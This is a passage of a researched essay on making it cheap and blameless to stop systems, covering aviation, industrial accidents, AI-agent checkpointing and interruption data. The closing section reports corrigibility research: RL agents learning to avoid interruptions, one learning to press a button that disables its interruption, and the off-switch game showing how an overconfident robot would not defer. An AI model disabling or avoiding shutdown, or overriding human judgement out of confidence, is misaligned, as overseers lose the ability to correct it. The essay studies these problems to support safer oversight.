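By far the largest difference between pilots who landed and those who went around was in how risky the approach seemed to them. The drawbacks of going around had some influence, since commercial pressure, peer pressure and reluctance all scored slightly higher among pilots who landed, but the gaps were small. Very few expected a reprimand for going around. Most of the pilots who landed seem to have done so because they saw little harm to avoid, which in the formula means they thought p or H was low.

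Some of them were probably right to land. Pilots who landed were more likely to have clear weather than those who went around (85% against 73%) and less likely to have wind shear, a sudden change in wind (13% against 20%). Crews also reported that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. So C includes a small chance of an accident, and Blajev and Curtis accept that crews should go around only when landing would be riskier. Nobody knows how often that was true among the 97%, because the survey didn't sort approaches by their actual risk.

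Pilots in the survey also said how far off the path or speed they would have to be on an imaginary approach before going around. Whether the runway offered good or poor braking made a particularly large difference to their answers, as the formula predicts, because a bad landing on a slippery runway does more harm. Pilots also thought they could still correct speed and rate of descent at about 500 feet, well below the height at which many policies require a go-around. They applied their own thresholds and regarded the official ones as unrealistic.

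A pilot who landed safely may remember the approach as less frightening than it was, which would skew the answers. The two groups were also very unequal in size, at 16% and 36% of the sample, so the random assignment may not have removed all bias. But the pilots who landed were more critical of their decision. Asked whether they should have decided differently, they averaged 4.15 out of 6, against 1.43 for those who went around.

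Of the pilots who went around, 56% recalled someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed. The prompts may have made the difference, or more alarming approaches may have led more people to speak up. Airline managers seemed to take little interest in the issue. Only 164 of 880 visits to a companion survey for them ended in a completed questionnaire.

Perez calls the unstable approach a "decision failure" because the pilot can go around and has been told to, but doesn't decide to. The low rate of go-arounds isn't inevitable, though. A couple of airlines told the project, off the record, that their crews go around in nearly 100% of the cases where policy requires it.

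### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Piper shared an oil pipeline to shore with two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan. The first explosion, at about 22:00, led to a break in Piper's oil line. An emergency valve there apparently failed to close tightly, so oil from Claymore and Tartan could flow back into the fire for as long as they kept pumping.

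The Tartan and Claymore platforms kept pumping oil long after the fire on Piper Alpha began. Macleod and Richardson (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, a review that draws on Lord Cullen's public inquiry, write that Tartan began to shut down oil production at about 22:40 and Claymore at about 23:00. The burning oil had heated the high-pressure gas lines, and the first of these burst at about 22:20. They think Piper Alpha was doomed from then on. An earlier halt to the oil would probably have made a difference, but only within about the first twenty minutes of the fire. Most of what a stop could have saved was already lost when Tartan began to shut down.

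Macleod and Richardson write that the other platforms were slow to shut down because they lost contact with Piper when the first explosions wrecked its control room and radio room. On this account, the people who could have stopped the oil delayed because they lacked information, rather than to protect production. Staff at Knight Capital had a similar problem, since they could see a large position building up but not where the trades came from. Making a shutdown on the other platforms cheaper would not have given them this information about Piper.

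The danger of a false activation did affect how the crew ran Piper's fire pumps, which could start automatically and spray seawater on a fire. The pumps drew in water through pipes below the platform, and a few years before the fire one of these pipes had sucked in a diver, who survived. The crew therefore switched the pumps to manual whenever divers were in the sea, which was so often that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time. On the night of the fire, smoke and flames kept everyone away from the controls, and Piper's own system put no water on any of the fires.

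Macleod and Richardson think the crew gave up the automatic response altogether because they found it easier to imagine a colleague's death in a pipe than a fire that threatened all 226 people on board. Other platforms switched to manual only while divers were working close to the inlets. It is uncertain how well the pumps would have worked after the explosion.

### The escalator at Davis station

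Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, a 40-year-old man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The moving steps caught his clothing and tightened his shirt around his throat. Perez, citing press reports, writes that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and that two briefly pulled at him. None pressed the marked stop button beside him. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that transit staff took more than 22 minutes to reach him. An employee then stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

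The harm from a false stop can hardly explain this. It would have made a few early travellers walk, with perhaps a small risk that someone would stumble, whereas leaving the escalator running could kill a man. That puts p* close to zero, so anyone who understood the situation should have pressed the button. Some riders may not have realised that the escalator was choking him, or may have assumed that someone else would deal with it. The two who pulled at him had clearly noticed that he was in trouble and were willing to help, but they probably didn't think of the button or didn't know they were allowed to press it.

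The transit authority, the MBTA, then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and this time a rider stopped it within about two minutes, according to Perez. She suffered a hand injury. Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports that the MBTA praised the rider and stressed that anyone may press the red button. In neighbouring Cambridge, the city's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises people to note where the buttons are as they approach an escalator.

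The campaign may well have helped, but two incidents aren't enough to tell. WHDH (2026), a Boston television station, reported that the rider who pressed the button in July was just ahead of the woman on the escalator. In February, many of the people who passed were on the staircase alongside. Months of news coverage of the death may also have taught people about the button, even without the campaign.

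In an older case described by Perez, Washington's transit authority avoided drawing attention to the stop buttons on its escalators because it worried that pranksters would press them and make people fall. It ordered prominent signs in 1989, after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Keeping the buttons inconspicuous had reduced false stops, but it had also made people with a good reason to press them less likely to know they were there.

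### How people interrupt AI agents

Nobody appears to have measured how much longer people wait in real AI incidents because of what they could lose by stopping the system. That would take a record of when the operator first suspected a problem, when they acted, and what they expected to lose from a mistaken stop. Summer Yue's messages in the OpenClaw case don't show whether she questioned the agent first because she was worried about losing its work or because she was confused. RAND's Michael Vermeer argues that companies hesitate because a shutdown disrupts their business. The formula shows why they might, but his claim is still an expert's judgement.

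The evidence on everyday interruptions is better. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can switch on full auto-approval. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
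|---|---|---|
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (at around 10 sessions) | about 9% |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |

Experienced users give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more often. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how they supervise. A beginner who approves every action in advance rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, played down the difference, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit, because the interruption rate nearly doubles but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

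Experienced users may interrupt more often for reasons other than watchfulness. Anthropic notes that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each step. Experienced users' turns may also be longer, giving them more time to interrupt. And people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the tool enough to continue. Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

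Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had got enough help to carry on alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or changed their request (5%). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but most of these users were steering the work rather than responding to an emergency.

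That is what one would expect when an unnecessary stop does little harm. Someone who interrupts Claude Code can usually read what it has done, type a sentence and let it continue. Software is also easier to check than most work, because people can test code before they release it. If interrupting the agent meant closing a shop for a day, few people would interrupt it just because it seemed slow. Anthropic's data come from a single product used mostly for programming, so they can't show how much less often people would interrupt a system that was more disruptive to stop.

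People also need to know when to interrupt. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test coding agents on ordinary lab tasks. In some cases, an agent seemed to have completed a task, and only a closer look revealed a shortcut or misaligned data. Passi and Singh argue that a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done. In the formula, this user's p doesn't rise, no matter how little is lost by stopping.

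Passi and Singh also warn that users may take the blame for failures they had no practical way to prevent. A user who sees no warning signs can respond to the threat of blame only by interrupting at random or putting up with the risk, even though blame gives them a larger share of H and so more reason to stop sooner.

### Watching a system that is usually right

A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 looked at how well people without formal coding experience can direct the agent. It mentions that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which is a long time to stay alert for problems that seldom occur.

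Sharing the job of stopping with a machine may make people slower at it. Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues (2025), in *Shared control impairs cognitive control*, tested response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action that has become inappropriate. Psychologists normally test this in people who are solely responsible for stopping. In this experiment, which imitated some features of a partly automated car, an AI often stopped the action for the participants. They became significantly slower at stopping, even when the AI did not step in.

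The one-page abstract doesn't give the size of the effect, and holding back a quick response is very different from deciding to shut down a company's agent. A delay too small to matter when a system manages a mailbox could matter a great deal when it drives a car. An automatic monitor that catches most faults is valuable, but the result is still a reason for caution, because the person backing up the monitor may react more slowly to the faults it misses.

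People also have to be paid to keep checking an AI system's work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises sharply as the system becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine.

A simplified example, not taken from the paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose checking one output properly costs an employee $1 worth of effort, and the employer pays a bonus for each error caught. If one output in ten is wrong, the employee has to check ten on average to find an error, so any bonus above $10 makes checking worthwhile. If one in a thousand is wrong, the bonus has to exceed $1,000. The employer could pay for each check instead, but would then need a way to tell a real check from a quick click on "approve".

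Bastani and Cachon conclude that a company may rationally decide not to use a better system, forgo human checks and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps its staff alert. They see more promise in systems with predictable weaknesses, because people can concentrate on the tasks where errors are likely. They are arguing about incentives and don't measure how late anyone stopped a real system.

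Even a fully alert operator waits longer to stop a more reliable agent. Suppose the agent becomes ten times more reliable, so that the operator's starting odds of a malfunction are 1 to 9,999. If a false stop costs $1,000, the operator now stops the agent after seven warning signs instead of four. If it costs $50,000, the operator waits for thirteen signs instead of nine. The operator is right to wait longer, because the same signs are now more likely to be a false alarm. But in the rare case that something is wrong, the agent does more damage before anyone steps in. To justify stopping after four signs again, the operator would have to cut the cost of a false stop from $1,000 to about $100.

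## How can stopping be made cheap and blameless?

Cutting the cost of a false stop from $1,000 to $100 is often realistic, because much of that cost depends on how the harness stores the agent's work. If an agent has worked for six hours and the only record is in a running program's memory, killing the program loses all six hours of work. Had the harness saved everything a minute earlier, the stop would lose only a minute of work. The person who stops the agent may also lose something, such as a manager's trust, which better software does little to prevent.

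### Saving the work

The mildest interruption is a pause between two steps. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause as suspending the agent where it is, saving its state and keeping a token that lets it resume. Pausing loses very little because a language model keeps no memory of its own between requests. The harness sends it the conversation each time, so the model can continue from the same text an hour later.

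Under that definition, a pause can have a time limit, after which the agent resumes by itself. This suits a short automatic check, but it is a poor default for a pause that a person has ordered. Railways used the opposite default. Staff used to clip small explosive charges to the rail to warn drivers of an obstruction. According to the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez quotes, a driver who heard a charge go off and then saw no signal had to act as if he had seen a danger signal. An agent should likewise stay paused while its operator is away.

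If a paused agent's state is held only in memory, it is lost when the process crashes or is killed. To resume the work afterward, the harness needs a saved record of that state, called a checkpoint. If the agent edits files, the checkpoint has to include both the conversation and the files, saved at the same moment. Otherwise the agent may resume with a conversation about a file that no longer exists.

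Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, measured how much each part matters. Their system saved a checkpoint at each of the model's decisions, so an agent that got stuck could return to an earlier checkpoint with a note on what had gone wrong. They tested this on 82 long engineering tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No going back | 62.2% |
| Files and conversation restored, with a note | 87.8% |
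| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Conversation not restored | 65.9% |
| No note | 51.2% |

Restoring the conversation but not the files was worse than never going back. Restarting from scratch also did badly. On a second set of tasks, agents that restarted with notes from earlier attempts completed 70.8%, compared with 78.7% for agents that carried on and 83.1% for those that could return to a checkpoint.

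In one task, an agent had correctly repaired a software library, then ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files. Restarting restored the files but lost the repair, while returning to the checkpoint just before the mistake restored the files and kept the repair. The agents in these tests chose when to go back, so the results don't measure how disruptive a human interruption would be, but an operator could use the same checkpoints.

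The checkpoints covered only the agent's working folder, so restoring one did not undo network requests or calls to outside services. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites several recent papers showing that an agent restored from a checkpoint may repeat such actions unless the system has recorded which ones the agent already carried out.

### A trip with a flight and no hotel

Suppose an agent has to book a $400 flight, then a hotel, and email the itinerary to its owner. The owner kills the harness just after it pays the airline.

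A well-built harness keeps a log on disk. Before sending the payment for a flight, it records what it is about to do and gives the request a unique number. When the airline confirms, it records the confirmation too. After a stop, the log shows what to do about the flight.

| Log entry for the flight | What happened | What to do on resuming |
|---|---|---|
| None | The harness never sent the payment | Pay |
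| Started and confirmed | The airline has the money | Go on to the hotel |
| Started, not confirmed | Unknown | Ask the airline, or repeat the request with the same number |

The last row is the awkward one because the payment may have failed or may have gone through just before the kill. If the harness pays again, the owner may end up with two tickets. The airline can prevent this by keeping a list of request numbers, so that it recognises a repeat and returns the original booking. Engineers call such a request idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. The harness has to save the number before the first attempt, because the airline would treat a new number as a new purchase.

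Once the flight's status is clear, the owner can let the agent continue. The agent should then recheck the hotel's price and availability, which may have changed during the stop.

If the owner no longer wants the trip, the agent needs a compensating action, which makes up for something it can't undo directly. Here it would cancel the flight and claim a refund. With several bookings, it would normally cancel the latest first, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Compensating actions come from a 1987 database paper, *Sagas*, which paired each step of a long job with a compensating step. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM applies this to agents by preparing the compensating actions when it plans the job and running them in reverse order if something fails.

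A refund may not fully undo a flight booking. The airline may keep a fee, and the cheap seat may be gone if the owner decides to rebook. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) therefore doesn't treat a refund as proof that an action's consequences are limited.

Delaying the payments would be better. The agent could place a temporary hold on a seat and a room, show the owner both, and pay only after the owner approves the whole trip. Stopping the agent before then would lose nothing, except perhaps a hold that expires. A stop could still fall between the two payments, but they would be only seconds apart. Similarly, an agent that writes emails can save them as drafts, and one that edits code can work on a separate copy.

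### How well agents recover

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested the difficult case in that table. In 12 business tasks, including renewing a subscription and wiring money, an outside service made a change but the connection dropped before the agent received the confirmation. For comparison, the paper also tested connections that failed before the change. The results below are for two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, and include only tasks that the agent could complete when nothing went wrong.

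| When the connection failed | How the agent tried to recover | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Trying again | 78% |
| After the change | Trying again | 21% |
| After the change | Request numbers, which only some services recognised | 33% |
| After the change | Request numbers, which every service recognised | 97% |

Retrying after the change produced duplicates, such as a second charge, in 58% of all trials. Two much smaller models recovered in 43% of cases by retrying, so a stronger model is not the remedy. Most of the improvement came from the services receiving the requests. A company can therefore reduce the disruption from stopping its agents by choosing suppliers whose services recognise repeated requests.

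Agents did worst when a failure interrupted a change with several parts. On four such tasks, retrying never worked, with or without request numbers. Checking what had already been done and then retrying worked in 26% of cases, all in one task. This is a good reason for a controlled stop to let the current tool call finish.

An operator can also allow only actions that can be undone. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) does this with agents that repair faulty cloud services. The system refuses any action it can't reverse, or replaces it with one it can. When an agent asks to delete a file, for example, the system moves the file to a backup. It also records each change and can reverse them in order if the repair makes things worse. The agents solved nine of 13 repair problems when they could undo a failed attempt before trying again, three when they tried again without undoing it, and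 two when they had only one attempt. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old, and the faults were in test systems.

Such a rule would exclude a lot of useful work. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools that agents can call, of which 203 do more than read. Their draft labels put 115 of these 203, or 57%, in the least reversible of five classes. These labels are rough. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample with AI help, only about half of his ratings matched the draft, and most of the rest were more pessimistic. The count also doesn't show how often agents use each tool.

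Many actions fall into this class because an exact undo is possible only if the earlier state was recorded in full, the agent has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Deleting a post, for example, doesn't fully undo it if someone has already read it. A manager at Rubrik, which sells a "rewind" for agents' changes to files, databases and code, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo (*how reversible is an agentic mistake*, 2026).

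Undoing an action can also do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, a colleague then added something, and restoring the old version erased the colleague's work. Merging the versions kept the addition if it was in a separate paragraph. If the two edits overlapped, the merge left the conflict for someone to settle. The longer an agent's mistake goes unnoticed, the more work other people will have built on top of it.

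Research on this is recent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents' memory and stored state, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back. None reported how often recovery succeeded after stored data was corrupted, or what resources recovery required.

### Cutting a model off while it reasons

A user may also interrupt a model while it is still reasoning, either to get an answer sooner or to correct the request. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested this on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They gave the models mathematics and programming problems and interrupted them between a tenth and nine tenths of the way through their reasoning.

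Forcing an immediate answer worked fairly well. Accuracy generally rose the later the interruption came, so a model that had done most of its reasoning could usually give a useful answer. But after an early interruption on a hard problem, some models kept reasoning inside the answer, which could make it ten times as long as normal and keep the user from getting a quick reply.

Telling models to hurry was riskier. It did little harm on easy problems, but on hard ones some models abandoned their reasoning within a few words, and accuracy fell by up to 30%.

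Corrections caused the largest losses, up to 60% when they arrived late. In one example, the user corrected the range of possible scores in a programming problem. The model reread the original problem, treated the correction as doubtful and kept using the old range. The researchers then added a sentence, written as if the model had produced it, confirming that the update came from the user. This fixed the issue on the two easier mathematics sets and helped on the harder problems.

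These were mostly small models with freely available weights, because companies such as OpenAI don't let outsiders insert text into a model's reasoning. None of the models used tools. For someone building a harness, the safer choice is probably to discard the unfinished reasoning and restart that step with the corrected request. This takes more computation on average than continuing, but the model doesn't have to reconcile two versions of the problem.

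Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, studied agents using websites. In one experiment, the user left out part of the request and supplied it about 60% of the way through. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed 91 of 165 tasks when it received this message and 22 when it didn't. The interruption seldom ruined a task, as each model failed between one and five tasks that it had completed without the message. None of the agents in this comparison had the full request from the start, so the results don't show how much better they would have done with it.

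In a typical failure, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. The agent might acknowledge the change but leave the old address in the form, and so report times for the wrong route. An operator who redirects an agent should therefore check the forms and files it has already filled in, as well as its reply.

### Protecting the person who stops

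Even when stopping loses no work, an employee may expect trouble for it. Toyota addresses this on its assembly lines by having workers who notice a problem pull a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if the two of them haven't fixed the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that workstation.

A Toyota worker who has a doubt can pull a cord to call a team leader, who quickly shares the decision. The worker doesn't have to choose between ignoring the doubt and halting the factory. Toyota treats a pull as useful information about the process rather than as the worker's failure. The cord's own effect is hard to judge because it depends on team leaders being nearby and having time to come. A company could give its staff a similar button that would hold back an AI agent's risky actions and call a colleague.

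Many airlines have no-fault policies that promise not to punish pilots for going around. But fear of punishment seems to be a small part of why pilots don't go around, since very few pilots in the Flight Safety Foundation's survey expected a reprimand for it. A no-blame policy can remove one reason not to stop, but it won't lead someone who sees no danger to stop.

Oil and construction companies often give workers "stop-work authority", the right to halt a task that looks unsafe without being penalized. This right is usually a promise in company policy, and workers won't use it unless they believe the promise. US federal law gives them a narrower right. Perez explains that it lets employees refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury. This protects the employee but does not stop the plant, and only "qualified operators" may carry out an emergency shutdown.

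California went further after a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in 2012. Since 2017, the state's refineries have had to let any employee recommend shutting down a process, partly or completely, if it looks dangerous. They must also let the qualified operator who runs the unit order the shutdown. This division makes sense because the person who first smells gas may not know how to shut the unit down safely. Perez gives no figures on how often employees have used the rule, so this example doesn't show what effect the policy has had.

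A company that runs agents could divide the decision similarly. Any employee who works with an agent could pause it, and someone with more training would decide whether to resume it, undo its actions or shut it down. Passi and Singh recommend giving people oversight duties only if they also get the time, training, authority and expertise to carry them out.

Passi and Singh note that when OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control" and could stop tasks at any point. But a stop button doesn't settle who will be held responsible for the lost work. An employer could settle this in advance by not counting time lost to a stop against the employee's targets, and by not asking for a justification before the stop takes effect.

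Managers also have to expect many false stops, because when a stop causes little disruption compared with the harm it could prevent, the best policy can produce 99 unnecessary stops for every useful one. If managers treat each unnecessary stop as an error, staff will soon learn to wait. A review can still be useful if reviewers look at the system first. They might ask which signs the employee saw, whether the screen could have shown more, and why stopping was as disruptive as it was.

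### Pranks, sabotage and harmful stops

If stopping is easy and nobody gets into trouble for it, some people will misuse it. Perez reports that the British train company Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018. These caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each, often for a whole trainload of people.

Railways have long fined people for misusing emergency stops. A London alarm handle in 1933 carried the warning "PENALTY £5 for improper use", and London's current rules make it an offence to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause". That wording protects a passenger who makes a reasonable mistake, but perhaps not one who panics over nothing. A company can be more lenient with its own staff and punish only those who knew that nothing was wrong. This is also easier to enforce with agents than with an escalator, because the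 harness can record who pressed the button.

Outsiders could abuse stops, for instance to keep a competitor's service offline. Checking the identity of anyone who requests a stop keeps most of them out. Attackers also gain less from each stop if stops disrupt little, though a 30-second pause every minute would still halve an agent's output. The operator can limit how often outsiders may pause an agent, or let customers pause only their own tasks, without limiting staff.

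Modern trains also make the alarm less drastic. At a platform it applies the brakes, but between stations it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform so passengers can get off safely. This reduces the harm from a prank and avoids stranding people in a tunnel during a real fire. But passengers have to know that someone has received the alarm. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm when smoke filled a carriage. They noticed little or no response and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

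A button that only calls a colleague could fail in the same way. It should confirm at once that the message has arrived, and if nobody responds soon, the harness should pause the agent anyway. When a worker pulls Toyota's cord, the line likewise stops by itself if the problem isn't solved in time.

Too many false alarms can also lead people to dismiss real ones. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms warned of high pressure during a toxic gas release. Staff attributed them to a common, long-standing problem with liquid collecting in the pipes, and four workers died. Staff who have seen an agent paused 50 times for the same harmless reason may likewise restart it without checking the cause. The operator should find and fix the recurring cause, as DuPont could have done with its pipes, rather than discourage pauses.

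The most serious objection is that interruption itself can do harm, even when everyone acts in good faith. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it on their own, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With the locomotive off, the air brakes lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

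The danger at Lac-Mégantic lay in the state in which the stop left the train. The firefighters had no reason to hesitate, and making the locomotive easier to switch off would not have reduced the risk. Canada's transport regulator responded with rules on securing trains once they have stopped. For the same reason, a pause should be easier to trigger than a shutdown when stopping an AI agent. After a pause, the harness is still running and can finish a half-made payment or hand a task to a person, whereas a shutdown ends any control the agent was providing. Even a pause can be dangerous if the agent is controlling a pump or a vehicle, because something else needs to keep that equipment steady in the meantime.

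## Will the AI system itself accept being interrupted?

Stopping an AI system can penalize the system as well as the person who stops it. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually favours the actions that earned more. If interruptions lower the reward, training can teach the system to avoid them. The system can learn this without any fear of being switched off, just as a delivery robot would learn to avoid a blocked aisle.

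### The robot that stays indoors

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which matters more. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. Outdoor work is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort, even though its owner chose the right rewards and still wants the boxes from outside.

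This robot never resists being stopped, but it gradually avoids the work during which people stop it, so testing the stop button would not reveal the problem.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested a more worrying version in a simple simulated warehouse. A program earns 50 points for reaching a goal, loses one point per step and has at most 100 steps. On the direct route, there is a 50% chance of an interruption that holds the program in place until time runs out. A detour takes it over a button that disables the interruption. If the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour 14, the direct route earns either 40 points or −100, an average of −30, while the detour always earns 36. Of the two learning methods tested, A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow was unaffected by the interruptions.

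Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving the interrupted runs out of the training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own. If supervisors step in mainly when a risky shortcut is going wrong, the remaining runs will show only the shortcuts that worked, and the system will learn to take them.

### Learning as if no stop will come

Orseau and Armstrong first change how an interruption appears to the learning program. In the warehouse example, the shutdowns look to the robot like part of the outdoor environment. In their scheme, the operator's signal temporarily overrides the robot's choice of actions, for example by making it stand still or step back from a cliff. The robot's experience then shows that it stood still, and gives it no evidence that carrying boxes brings little reward.

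The scheme has three parts: a rule I for when to interrupt, a policy π_INT that the robot follows during an interruption, and a probability θ that a triggered interruption takes hold. If π is the robot's own policy, it takes action a after history h with probability

θ·I(h)·π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a | h)

A system is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. An operator can impose interruptions on any policy, as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out, but the difficulty lies in what the system learns from them.

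Two classic learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ on exactly this point. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward after taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward just received, r, and the value of what comes next:

Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) among all actions a′ in the next situation s′

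Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the system actually took

Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. For simplicity, this example sets γ to 1 and covers a single trip outside. Q-learning values the trip at 1, the reward for carrying a box, because that is the best action available outside. It does this even for rainy days, when the operator made the robot stand still, so going outside still beats sorting, which is worth 0.6. Sarsa uses the robot's actual actions. Because the robot stood still half the time, Sarsa's estimate falls to 0.5 and the robot stays indoors.

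A small change fixes Sarsa. When an interruption imposes an action, the modified version calculates the target with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead. Such details matter in practice. Rainbow, a member of the Q-learning family, was unaffected by interruptions only after Leike and colleagues made sure it recorded the action forced on it rather than the one it had proposed.

The mathematical guarantee requires the system to keep trying every action in every situation, and interruptions that always take effect can prevent this. So θ has to start below 1 and approach it over time. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets θ to 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a situation. A stop would then fail one time in ten after 100 visits and one time in a hundred after 10,000. The proof allows lower failure rates but not zero. An emergency stop that sometimes fails is unacceptable,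 so the result is better suited to routine corrections during training.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a version for an idealised learner that is too powerful for any real computer to run. They offer it as a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system must resist shutdown. But they leave open whether all learning methods can be adapted, including those that adjust a system's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. A2C, which learned to press the button, adjusts behaviour directly, as do many methods for training language models.

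Planned stops also require different behavior from the system. If an operator halts a system at 2 a.m. every night, the system should bring its work to a convenient point beforehand, but a system that has learned to act as if no stop will come has no incentive to do so.

### Compensating the system

Another approach, utility indifference, gives the system extra reward to make up for what it loses when interrupted. In the simulated warehouse, an uninterrupted run on the direct route earned 40 points. If an interrupted run also earns 40 instead of −100, the direct route always earns 40 and the detour earns 36, so the program leaves the button alone.

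The reward for an interrupted run has to be set accurately. If it is only 30, the direct route averages 35 and the detour is better again. If it is 50, the program does best when someone interrupts it, so it would learn to cause interruptions if it could. An agent that gets a generous reward for stopping on request might learn to alarm its supervisor whenever a task looked difficult. A system can also learn to seek shutdown without any such reward. If it loses a point with each step and cannot reach the goal, it scores higher by being switched off than by carrying on.

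Accurately compensating a system for being shut down doesn't remove every incentive to avoid or manipulate shutdown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that if the compensation equals the reward the system would have expected from the moment it reached the place where someone can stop it, the system may still gain by avoiding that place. In one example, it accepts shutdown only because avoiding it would bring slightly less reward. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds that the task itself may give the system a separate reason to press or disable the stop button, which the compensation doesn't cancel. It proposes building the button so that tampering would consume resources the system could otherwise use for its task.

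*Human Control* (2023) describes a further limit, which is that a compensated system plans as if a shutdown instruction could not occur. It doesn't oppose the stop, but it has no reason to keep the stop mechanism working or to avoid leaving a payment half finished.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a positive reason for a system to keep its off switch. In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

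Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Wait for a human who is always right | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the human blocks the action when it would do harm. The off switch is worth four points by the robot's own standard of what is good.

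People make mistakes, though. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

At an error rate of 10%, waiting is still worth 5. At 40% it is worth 2, the same as acting immediately, and above that the robot does better without the human.

The threshold is 40% because that is how often the robot would be wrong if it acted on its own. More generally, if the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, and the human errs with probability e, waiting beats acting by 10 × (1 − p − e), so the robot gains from waiting only if the human errs less often than the robot would. A robot that is 99% sure of its action should wait only for someone who errs less than once in a hundred decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in the extreme case, a robot that is certain what the human wants will defer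 only to a human who never errs.

Sometimes that is reasonable. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But the robot calculates this using its own estimate of p, so an overconfident robot has as little reason to wait as one that is justifiably sure. The overconfident robot is the one people most need to be able to stop.

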